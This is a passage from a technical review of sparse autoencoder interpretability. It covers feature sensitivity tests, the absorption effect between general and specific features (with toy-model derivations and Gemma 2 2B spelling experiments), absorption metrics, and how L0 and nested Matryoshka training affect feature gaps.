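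Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. In 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, it was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at one million. It still fell when the researchers reweighted the features to give every SAE the same distribution of firing frequencies, and when they changed the 90% cutoff. Average sensitivity also fell with width across the seven types of SAE in SAEBench, including a nested design intended to avoid the problems of wide SAEs. At a fixed width, SAEs with more features active at once (a higher L0) had higher sensitivity.

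The lower average suggests that features in wide SAEs have boundaries that are harder to infer from examples. These boundaries may be irregular, as absorption would make them, or they may follow distinctions too fine for the generator to notice. Splitting alone would not lower the average. If a wide SAE replaces a mathematics feature with one for algebra and one for geometry, the examples and the generated texts both become narrower, so each new feature could still score 1.

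Overlap between features could have the same effect. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reports that many distinct SAE features fit the same explanation. A text that resembles one feature's examples may therefore activate a different feature with a nearly identical description. Tian and colleagues scored each feature alone and suggest that later work look for groups of features that cover a concept together.

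### Whether people can see the difference

A feature might also fail to fire because the generator wrote poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues had annotators compare each text with a feature's activating examples and rate it as indistinguishable, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. The annotators did not know where each text came from. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

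| Text shown with the examples | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Generated text that failed to activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Text generated for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

This is good evidence that the generator produced texts on the intended subject. The sample is too small to show that the failed texts were as good as real ones, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 22 percentage points worse to 14 better. But the annotators would have noticed if most of the misses had come from off-topic texts.

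An "indistinguishable" rating also makes some narrower concepts unlikely. Suppose a feature fires only on recommendations of neuroscience books, but the generator writes about nerve growth instead. A reader who has just seen several book recommendations would notice the change.

### Distinctions that readers do not draw

The feature may still be reliable. The annotators judged whether texts looked alike, while the SAE's encoder works on the network's activations, which can differ between texts that look alike to a person. For example, their tokens can differ. The researchers' prompt illustrates the task with a feature that fires on the word "resource" in code and in ordinary prose. Tokenizers often use different tokens for a word with a space before it and for the same letters inside a longer name, such as a variable name. A feature could respond to only one of these forms with perfect reliability,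 while a reader would see the same word on every line.

Similarly, other text in a new passage might stop a feature from firing, even though the filter ensures that the feature doesn't need distant context to fire on its own examples. *Beyond a Bag of Features (2026)* describes experiments with artificial data in which the true features were known. When the researchers combined concepts in one input, some SAE features that had fired on the separate concepts stopped firing, while few unexpected features fired. The effect was clearest in small SAEs, so it may not carry over to Gemma Scope. If it does, a generated text could contain the right concept but fail to activate the feature because of the other text around it.

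A feature might also depend on what the model is about to write. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the text that activates a feature with the words that strengthening the feature makes more likely. For 71% of the 215 features analysed, the two did not express the same concept. One feature fired on text about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A feature like this might fire only where a place name could come next, and an annotator comparing the subjects of two passages would be unlikely to look for that. The researchers didn't test whether any feature behaves this way.

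The choice of examples causes a different problem, because fifteen snippets can't show the full range of a feature that fires on thousands of passages, and ten of the fifteen are the strongest cases. A generator working from these will tend to write typical cases, on which the feature is most likely to fire. The score would then be too high, because the test would leave out the less typical passages where misses may be common.

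Tian and colleagues checked whether the generated texts copied real examples by looking for runs of identical tokens that end at the activating token. A generated text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples. Two generated texts were somewhat more alike than two real ones, sharing at least two tokens in 27.9% of pairs compared with 18.0%. The generated texts are therefore new, but they can still describe the same typical case in different words.

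The score can therefore be too low because the generator missed a hidden distinction, or too high because it produced mostly typical cases. A high score is easier to interpret, since it shows that the feature fires reliably on a recognisable kind of text, at least in typical cases. A low score could mean that the feature is insensitive, or that it reliably detects something that neither the language model nor the annotators recognised.

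### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

Testing with paraphrases can distinguish some of these cases. The generator is meant to preserve every trait the examples share, including their phrasing, while a paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the phrasing. A feature that detects a turn of phrase could therefore score well on the generated texts and badly on paraphrases.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. For each model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into text without reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

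They then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. A language model proposed what each might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted as a miss only if the activation fell below 5% of the highest value on the original examples. All 248 features had counterexamples of both kinds. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". In one example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates the feature, while an argument about rational numbers does not.

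Here the misses and the false alarms both suggest that the feature tracks phrases common in reasoning rather than reasoning itself. Under the label "reasoning", it misses arguments that lack these phrases and fires on other text that has them. Many of these errors disappear if the label describes the phrases instead. The phrases also occur outside reasoning, so they are not a subconcept of it. However, the search had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are, and a fairly good detector of reasoning might fail the same test.

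Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used paraphrases to measure a rate. Their definition is

$$S_i = P(\text{feature } i \text{ fires on a paraphrase} \mid \text{it fires on the original})$$

They studied TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score on each input and keep only the *k* highest. For GPT-2, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, and measured the average sensitivity of features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as *k* rose from 32 to 128, but varied only between 0.570 and 0.589 across widths from 3,072 to 12,288.

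Most of the losses occurred near the cutoff. Among the activations closest to it, 94.1% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. One feature fell from 128th, the last place that counted, to 155th when the sentence was reworded. The paraphrase kept the content, so a narrower subject can't explain such a miss. But the feature may have been tracking a detail of the wording, which is why Huang, Jiang and colleagues call their measure "a reliability probe, not a semantic oracle".

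These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls with width and rises when more features are active, but the two studies measure different things. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features and an L0 of about 100, the average feature fires on about 0.01% of tokens, so the "rare" features in the GPT-2 study are common by comparison. The GPT-2 study also averaged the activations over a whole text before checking which features fired. It counted every active feature, however weak, whereas Tian and colleagues' generated texts mostly imitate strong examples. Raising *k* lets in more weak activations, which a small change in wording can remove, but it might also make it easier for a text that closely resembles the strong examples to activate the feature.

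A higher survival rate is not always an improvement. Huang, Jiang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the wording changes. On texts they had not used to choose the objective, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555. A separate measure of how well active features persist rose by 6.5 percentage points on true paraphrases, but also by about 5.5 points on mismatched ones. Much of the gain in persistence may therefore come from features firing more readily on any text.

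### Testing both sides of the boundary

Tian and colleagues proposed using generated texts to study the boundary between inputs that activate a feature and inputs that do not. Recent automated systems do something similar, but they start from a label. Liu and colleagues' system generates texts that should activate the feature according to its label, and closely related texts that should not. It then measures coverage, which is the feature's sensitivity under that label, and rejection, which is the share of the closely related texts on which the feature stays inactive.

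If coverage is low, the system can narrow the label to the pattern it has observed and write new texts. If rejection is low, it can add explicit exclusions. In up to ten rounds, the combined score for 100 Gemma Scope features rose from 82.1% to 91.4%. The features did not change, so at least some of the original misses probably came from labels that were too broad.

The size of the improvement is less certain because each new label has new test texts and its own activation threshold, and the system keeps the best of several attempts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used a similar loop, with 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. With the two stronger language models they tried, a revised label outranked the original for about 80% of features. But each original was ranked against up to four revised labels. With four, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time even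 if all five were equally good.

The individual cases are more convincing. The label for the French feature changed to mention informal French, and the label for another feature narrowed to Spanish verb forms that express desire. For a third feature, code and equations remained about as plausible a label as technical and scientific writing, and the system marked the feature as having several meanings.

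## How a specific feature takes over part of a general one

A more careful label removes many misses, but it helps little when the missed inputs have nothing in common that a label could name. For example, a feature may fire on most words that start with S but not on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced gaps like this to SAE training. They named the effect absorption, and it is the best understood cause of misses.

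Absorption arises when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S" or "pig" implies "mammal". If a feature for "short" is already active, a feature for the first letter adds no information. The SAE needs fewer active features if the "short" feature also contributes the first letter to the reconstruction while the general "starts with S" feature stays off. The reconstruction is still correct, but the general feature doesn't activate on "short", and its label doesn't indicate this exception.

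### A toy model of absorption

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data, where they knew what the SAE should find. They chose four perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space and made each input the sum of its active directions. One direction, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs, and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four features on 100 million of these inputs. When the directions were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly, one per feature.

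The researchers then made one of the rarer directions, the child, occur only with the parent, while keeping the child's overall frequency at 5%. After retraining, the parent's feature fired only when the child was absent. The child's feature still fired exactly when the child was present, but its decoder now wrote both the parent and child directions. The features for the two independent directions were unaffected.

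The table below compares this absorbed solution with a faithful one, in which each feature fires whenever its direction is present. It leaves out the two independent directions, which add the same amount to the loss in both solutions.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active features, faithful | Active features, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither direction | 75% | None | None |
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent | Parent |
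| Parent and child | 5% | Parent and child | Child |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly. When an input contains both the parent and the child, the faithful solution uses both features, and each adds its own direction. In the absorbed solution, the child's feature adds both directions by itself, so the parent's feature misses 0.05/0.25, or 20%, of the inputs that contain the parent.

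Training with the loss given earlier doesn't count active features directly. It penalises each activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector. On an input with both directions, the faithful solution pays 1 + 1 = 2. The absorbed solution writes a single vector, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, and pays only √2, or about 1.41. The average penalties are therefore

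$$\text{faithful: } 0.20\times 1+0.05\times 2=0.30$$

$$\text{absorbed: } 0.20\times 1+0.05\times\sqrt{2}\approx 0.27$$

Absorption lowers the penalty by about 10% and leaves the reconstruction error at zero, so the total loss falls. The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives 0.25 instead of 0.27 because it penalises only activations, not the size of the child's decoder vector, but the conclusion is the same.

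Their proof also covers the steps between the two solutions. Call the parent direction **u** and the child direction **v**, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's feature has the encoder **u** − δ**v** and the decoder **u**, while the child's feature has the encoder **v** and the decoder **v** + δ**u**. On an input with both directions, the parent's feature has activation 1 − δ, the child's has activation 1, and the output is

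$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{u}+(\mathbf{v}+\delta\,\mathbf{u})=\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect at every value of δ. With the length of the decoder included, the penalty on this input is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradual training can move from the faithful solution to the absorbed one without first making the reconstruction worse.

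The incentive for absorption remains under a different sparsity rule. Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an SAE that has no sparsity penalty but is limited to an average of two active features per input. The data had twelve directions, with a parent active on 40% of inputs, a child active on 60% of those, and ten independent directions active on 15% each. A faithful SAE would need 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active features on average, which exceeds the limit, while one with absorption needs only 1.90. Absorption therefore improves reconstruction here by leaving room for other features, and it again appeared clearly in the trained SAE.

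### When the general feature only weakens

In these experiments, an active direction always had a strength of exactly 1. Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's strength vary, which is more realistic. The parent's feature then often fired weakly rather than not at all, an effect they call partial absorption.

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Activation of parent's feature | Activation of child's feature |
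|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Judging by these numbers, the child's feature writes a nearly fixed amount of the parent direction, about 0.78, whenever it fires. The parent's feature then adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent has strength 1.00 and 0.12 when it has strength 0.90. At strength 0.75 there is nothing left to add, so the parent's feature does not fire. The parent's feature, which detects the parent when it occurs alone, therefore adds only a small correction when the child is also present.

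The number of misses therefore depends on what counts as firing. A test that accepts any activation would record a hit at 0.22, while one that requires half the maximum, like the label test of He and colleagues, would record a miss. Misses can also look like a failure on faint examples when the real cause is a second feature.

Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another version, this happened 5% of the time, and a child feature that always included part of the parent's direction would be wrong on those inputs. Absorption still occurred but was weaker. When both directions were present, the parent feature's activation fell to 0.67 instead of zero.

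Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that both hard and soft absorption also occur in SAEs trained on images. In a sound hierarchy, an image that strongly activates a "tennis racket" feature should strongly activate "tennis" too. In hard absorption, the general feature switches off. In soft absorption, it weakens as the specific feature strengthens. They found that both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies in the SAEs they tested.

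### The "S" feature and the word "short"

To find absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept with known answers, so they chose the first letter of a word. They showed Google's Gemma 2 2B a list of words, each followed by its first letter, and ended the list with a word whose letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at that last word, then trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE feature that best matched it.

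In one SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect detector. But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085 fired instead. Its top examples are all variants of "short", so its label would not mention spelling.

The decoder of feature 1085 points slightly towards "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe direction is 0.12 (0 means the directions are at right angles, 1 means they are identical), about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 usually does on S-words, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 usually does.

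This arithmetic shows that feature 1085 could carry the first letter, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers ablated features, which means setting their activations to zero. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that nothing else would change. They then measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6 points. No other feature had an effect close to 0.5.

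The drop might also have occurred because later layers work out the first letter from the word's meaning and identity, which feature 1085 presumably also represents. To test this, the researchers repeated the ablation after taking the probe direction out of feature 1085's contribution. The ablation now left the feature's "starts with S" part in place and removed everything else the feature contributes. The large effect disappeared, which shows that the model got the letter from the small component along the probe direction rather than from the rest of the feature's content.

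The two experiments are good evidence that the missing information was available and affected the output through a feature that nobody would have checked. Setting feature 6510 to zero to stop the model from using the letter S would have had no effect on "short".

### Counting absorbed tokens

Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a measure that a program can compute for every letter. The program first finds the letter's main features. It starts with the best single feature and adds another only if that raises F1 by more than 0.03, which allows for letters covered by two features, such as one for capital L and one for lower-case l. It then collects the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main features.

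For each of these tokens, a faster approximation of the ablation test estimates how much every active feature contributes to the correct answer. The token counts as absorbed if the most important feature has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other feature. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

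The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases. They report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0, because a typical absorbing feature is far ahead of the rest. The cosine threshold mainly saves time by discarding features that are clearly unrelated to the letter.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in SAEs with a lower L0 and in wider SAEs. Both trends fit the toy model. A low L0 puts more pressure on the SAE to activate fewer features, and a wide SAE has more features for specific words that can activate in place of the general one.

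*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect of L0 using 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, absorption affected 22% to 32% of tokens at an L0 of 20 to 40. In every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, it affected at most 2.4%. But a high L0 made features too broad. At an L0 of 640, the main feature for a letter fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, on average.

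The original rate is probably too low, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It requires the main features to be completely inactive, so it ignores partial absorption. It also requires one feature to have a much larger effect than the others, so it misses cases where several features absorb the concept together. And it can't be used in the later layers. By about layer 18, Gemma 2 2B has already copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will write the answer, so switching off features at the word has almost no effect, whether or not absorption is present.

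### How SAEBench changed the measure

To address these problems, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) changed the measure for *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for comparing SAEs. They had inspected individual cases and found that in some SAEs, most absorption was partial, shared among several features, or both. Their version replaces the ablation by calculating how much of the letter's direction each feature supplies.

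Let **w** be the probe's direction, with length 1. A feature with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ contributes $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}$ along it. Write *M* for the total contribution of the main features and *A* for the total of all other features with positive contributions. If the probe classifies the token correctly and *M* is smaller than the amount of **w** in the model's own activation, the token's score is

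$$\text{absorption score}=\frac{A}{A+M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's result is the average score over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the toy example where the parent's feature fires at 0.22, the child's feature supplies the other 0.78, so the score would be 0.78. The original measure would not count this input because the parent's feature is still active.

The new measure works at every layer and runs faster, but it no longer shows that the model uses the direction the other features supply. Its standard settings also set no minimum for the similarity between a feature and the probe, the share that the other features must supply, or the strength of any single contribution. Many small, accidental overlaps with the probe direction can therefore add up to a high score.

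*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a stricter version, full absorption, which also uses the projection but counts only clear cases. The main features must be inactive, and one other feature must account for at least 40% of the projection and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. Zhang and colleagues used almost the same rule for the figures above.

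Different measures of absorption can reverse a comparison between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in the standard ReLU design than in any other type they tested. Zhang and colleagues, who used SAEs from the same collection, found at most 7.8% absorption in ReLU SAEs but up to 32% in TopK ones. This is probably because ReLU SAEs with a low L0 often have no real feature for a letter. The best candidates fired on only 9% to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other single feature took over on the rest. The SAEBench score counts the combined traces of the letter in other features as absorption, whereas the strict rule requires one feature to carry a large share.

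The effect of width is more consistent. Absorption scores in SAEBench got worse with width for every type of SAE, though only slightly for a nested design in which the first features must reconstruct the input without the rest. How much the scores vary by chance is less clear. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench's general quality scores and found several unreliable, but left out absorption because it measures one particular failure.

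Almost all of these results come from first letters. Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026) includes a small preliminary check that applied both kinds of measure to whether a word is capitalised. A version of the projection measure that looks for one dominant feature found absorption in 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation measure found none in 727 tokens on Gemma 2 2B and none in 273 on the larger Gemma 2 9B. The larger model could do the task, and the ablation measure did detect absorption in that model's spelling. Dvořák suspects that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several features (an effect related to hedging), so no single feature replaces the main one. The check covers only one property with enough data and one family of SAEs, and the 12% is only slightly above the rate for random directions.

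### Absorbing features are often not subconcepts

In the toy model, the feature that takes over belongs to a subconcept, since the child never occurs without the parent. The word "short" follows this pattern, but many other cases do not. Zhang and colleagues describe a small TopK SAE whose main feature for S is 3477. It missed 682 S-tokens in the test set, and 486 of these met the strict rule for absorption. Feature 2108 alone was responsible for 306 of those 486, including "stasis" and "STOR".

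Feature 2108 detects the letters "st" anywhere in a token. Only 56% of the tokens on which it fires start with S, and the rest include "estanding" and "RestController". "Starts with S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither includes the other. Across 31 SAEs, Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, and about half of the tokens on which these features fired did not start with the relevant letter. Many of the features detected a word or word stem along with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

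They also report that none of the 7,067 features fired mainly where the main feature it replaced also fired. This result is less informative, because a feature counts as absorbing only if it fires where the main feature does not. Even the toy model would give the same result, since the parent's feature never fires when the child's does. The tokens outside the letter are the evidence that absorption does not require a strict hierarchy.

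The toy model doesn't fully explain this. In the toy model, absorption was only partial when the child occurred without the parent just 5% of the time. Yet feature 2108 replaces the main feature completely on hundreds of tokens, even though 44% of the tokens it fires on start with something else. Part of the explanation may be that TopK SAEs keep only the highest-scoring features. When a specific feature fired and the main one did not, the main feature usually still had a positive score, but other features scored higher. At an L0 of 20, its score was positive on 85% to 96% of such tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a randomly chosen feature.

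In these cases, the main feature typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th in SAEs that kept 80 or more features. That is high among tens of thousands, but a slightly higher limit would still not have included it. In contrast, when Huang, Jiang and colleagues reworded sentences, they found features that only narrowly missed the cutoff.

Absorption also leaves many misses unexplained. Only 19% of the tokens missed by the SAEs' best features for a letter were absorbed. For example, the main feature for B missed 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and only one of them was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses to the model, which represents the first letter of these words weakly. Across SAEs, the share of tokens that the main features missed was almost unrelated to the absorption rate (correlation 0.15). So a low sensitivity score is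 not evidence of absorption unless another feature carries the missing information.

### Which half of the feature gives it its concept

After absorption, a feature's encoder and decoder no longer match. Feature 6510's encoder detects "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words", while its decoder still writes roughly "starts with S". If the encoder defines the concept, the feature is a good detector of an odd category and "short" is not a miss, but if the decoder defines it, the feature misses part of a broad concept.

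The argument for labelling a feature by its encoder is that the encoder determines when the feature fires. Someone who uses the feature as a detector needs to know when it won't fire, and the decoder doesn't show that. Sensitivity and specificity also depend only on when the feature fires. A label that lists the exceptions lets a reader predict how the feature will behave on "short".

However, the exceptions do not form a recognisable category. In a TopK SAE with 65,000 features and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing features per letter, so a full label would need dozens of exceptions. They also took 120 pairs of features that often fire together and asked a language model to describe the inputs on which one feature fires and the other does not. The descriptions did no better than chance. When they asked for descriptions of the inputs on which both features fire, 31%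 fitted well. These were not absorbing pairs, but the result suggests that "A except B" is rarely a meaningful category.

The exceptions also depend on the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption of a given letter varied widely between SAEs of the same network. So a word can be an exception in one SAE and an ordinary example in another, even though the network processes it the same way. The encoder's concept therefore depends partly on how a particular SAE divided the examples among its latents.

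The decoder is less sensitive to this. In the toy model, the decoder of the parent's feature matched the true direction perfectly even though the encoder had a gap. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction. When a researcher turns a feature up to influence the model, the feature adds that same decoder direction whatever the input.

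A feature's decoder direction has no meaning until someone connects it to inputs or effects. Chanin and colleagues could say that feature 6510 writes "starts with S" because they had a probe to compare it with, and the cosine similarity was still only about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that most main features for a letter respond when the letter is near the start of a token, not only when it comes first. The main feature for B, for instance, also fires on "getBean". It would be even harder to say what the decoder writes for a vaguer concept, such as harmful requests.

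Defining a feature's concept by its decoder also gives a strange result for the absorbing feature. In the toy model, the child's decoder writes both the parent and the child. By that standard, the concept of feature 1085 would be "short, and starts with S". Since every "short" starts with S, this picks out the same inputs as "short" alone, so studying only when the feature fires would not reveal the extra part.

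*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* therefore treats a feature as the pair of encoder and decoder. There is independent evidence that a single description seldom covers both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on activating inputs usually predicted new activations better, while those based on a feature's effects predicted its effects better. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about trucks and promotes words such as "freight" and "loading". In absorption, the encoder and decoder concern the same concept, but the encoder covers less of it.

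For absorption, it makes more sense to keep the broad concept and call "short" a miss. The network still represents the first letter of "short", and the decoder of feature 6510 still writes approximately that direction, but the feature doesn't fire on the word because another feature supplies the same content. Suppose instead that the "brain sciences" feature tracks a real subconcept and detects only discussions of books and courses. Its decoder should then write something specific to those discussions, and that content should be absent from the passage about nerve fibres and scar tissue. If the passage did contain the feature's direction and another active feature supplied it, absorption would be the better explanation. A second feature fires near the word "brain" where the first does not, but this is consistent with either account because it shows only when the second feature fires, not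 what it writes.

A mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder might also help to find absorption without a list of correct answers. In the toy model, the parent's encoder contains a negative amount of the child direction, which its decoder lacks. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for this pattern, but they warn that an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. *Broken Latents* explains that this kind of absorption requires a mismatch, because a feature can leave a gap only if it detects one direction and writes another. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that forcing the encoder and decoder to be identical removed absorption in the toy model. The SAEs in SAEBench start training with matching encoders and decoders, but training can then make them differ.

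## How training choices widen or narrow a feature

Changing how an SAE is trained can close a gap in a feature. Retraining only the SAE leaves the network's activations unchanged, so a gap that closes this way came from the SAE, not from the network's concept.

This inference rests on several assumptions. Feature order differs between SAEs, so the researcher has to match features, usually by decoder direction or with a probe. Matching the original feature to a broader one would make the gap seem to close. The new feature must also keep its specificity. The difference has to be larger than a new random seed alone would produce, and the new training method must not have created the broader response. A gap that survives retraining is inconclusive, because it may reflect the network's own concept or a fault shared by every SAE in the comparison.

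### Allowing more features to fire

L0 is the simplest setting to vary. Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with different L0s in their first-letter tests. For each letter, they used the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. These features had high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. F1, which combines the two measures, peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. No SAE matched the probe, and the researchers warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results because they varied by letter.

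Raising L0 therefore closes gaps partly by making features fire more readily on everything. If the "S" feature begins to fire on "short" but also on words that start with other letters, we learn little about the original gap. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same trade-off in large artificial datasets with known concepts, so it can arise from SAE training alone.

L0 can also change which concepts a feature mixes together. An earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), tested this on artificial data with five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. A second SAE started at the correct solution but was limited to an average of 1.8 active features. Training moved it away from that solution,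 and the features for the other four concepts each took on part of the first concept's direction. When the first concept tended not to occur with the others, their features took on a negative part of its direction instead.

By the same logic, a "French poetry" feature in a language model could contain a small negative "Harry Potter" component. If the encoder contained it too, the feature would fire less strongly on French poetry that mentions Harry Potter, or might not fire at all, and the feature's label wouldn't suggest why.

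These mixtures reduce the reconstruction error. In a larger version of the experiment, with 50 concepts and an average of 11 per input, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so a researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Training at an L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many features intact, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many incorrect features at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones. An SAE that has already learned a mixture may keep it, so a retraining test should start from scratch.

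The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when features mix the same concepts. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, probes that used a few SAE features also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

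A value near 200 is well above the best range in the first-letter tests. This may be because the studies used different SAEs and tasks, but it may also be that no single L0 suits every feature. At an L0 of 750, the researchers saw signs that some features had become purer and others more mixed, and they suspect that this L0 was too low for some features and too high for others. They also warn that their similarity measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one.

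### Nested SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss instead. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several SAEs of increasing width, each of which includes all the features of the smaller ones. Apart from a term that revives inactive features, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{m\in M}|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m|^2$$

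Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features alone, and *M* is the list of widths. For Gemma 2 2B, the widths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct every input without the others, which favours general concepts, while later features can add detail.

The toy model of absorption shows why this protects a general feature. The parent concept occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. Suppose the inner SAE contains only the parent's feature, and the outer SAE adds the child's. Absorption would leave the outer SAE's reconstruction perfect, but on inputs with both concepts it would raise the inner SAE's squared error from 1 to 2, because the reconstruction would then lack the parent as well as the child. Since these are 5% of inputs, the average loss would rise by 0.05. Even if both levels have a sparsity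 penalty, absorption would reduce the total penalty by only about 0.08λ. The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.00003 in the original toy model.

The argument assumes that the inner SAE learns the parent's direction. According to *HiPACE* (2026), the nested loss does not guarantee this without a further assumption about the data or the training.

At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05 in the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE, a standard design that limits the number of active features across a batch rather than for each input. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Both SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so the comparison is close to an ideal retraining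 test, and most of the first-letter absorption in the BatchTopK SAE was a product of its training.

Bussmann and colleagues also give an example that doesn't involve spelling, from SAEs trained on a small language model that had learned from children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature stopped firing on "Lily" and "Sue", which had features of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a separate feature for each of the two names and a general feature for female names that fired on both. Someone who saw only the 1,000-feature SAE might have concluded that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name. This is a single case, chosen for illustration, but it shows that a wide SAE can have a general feature without this gap.

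However, Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs too. The two results are compatible because they concern different features. The absorption test covers features for 26 very general concepts, the kind that nested training should protect. The sensitivity average covers features from the whole SAE, and in the widest SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, 53% of features belong only to the outermost level. Nested training does not stop features within the same level from absorbing one another, so many narrower features may still have gaps.

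### Hedging

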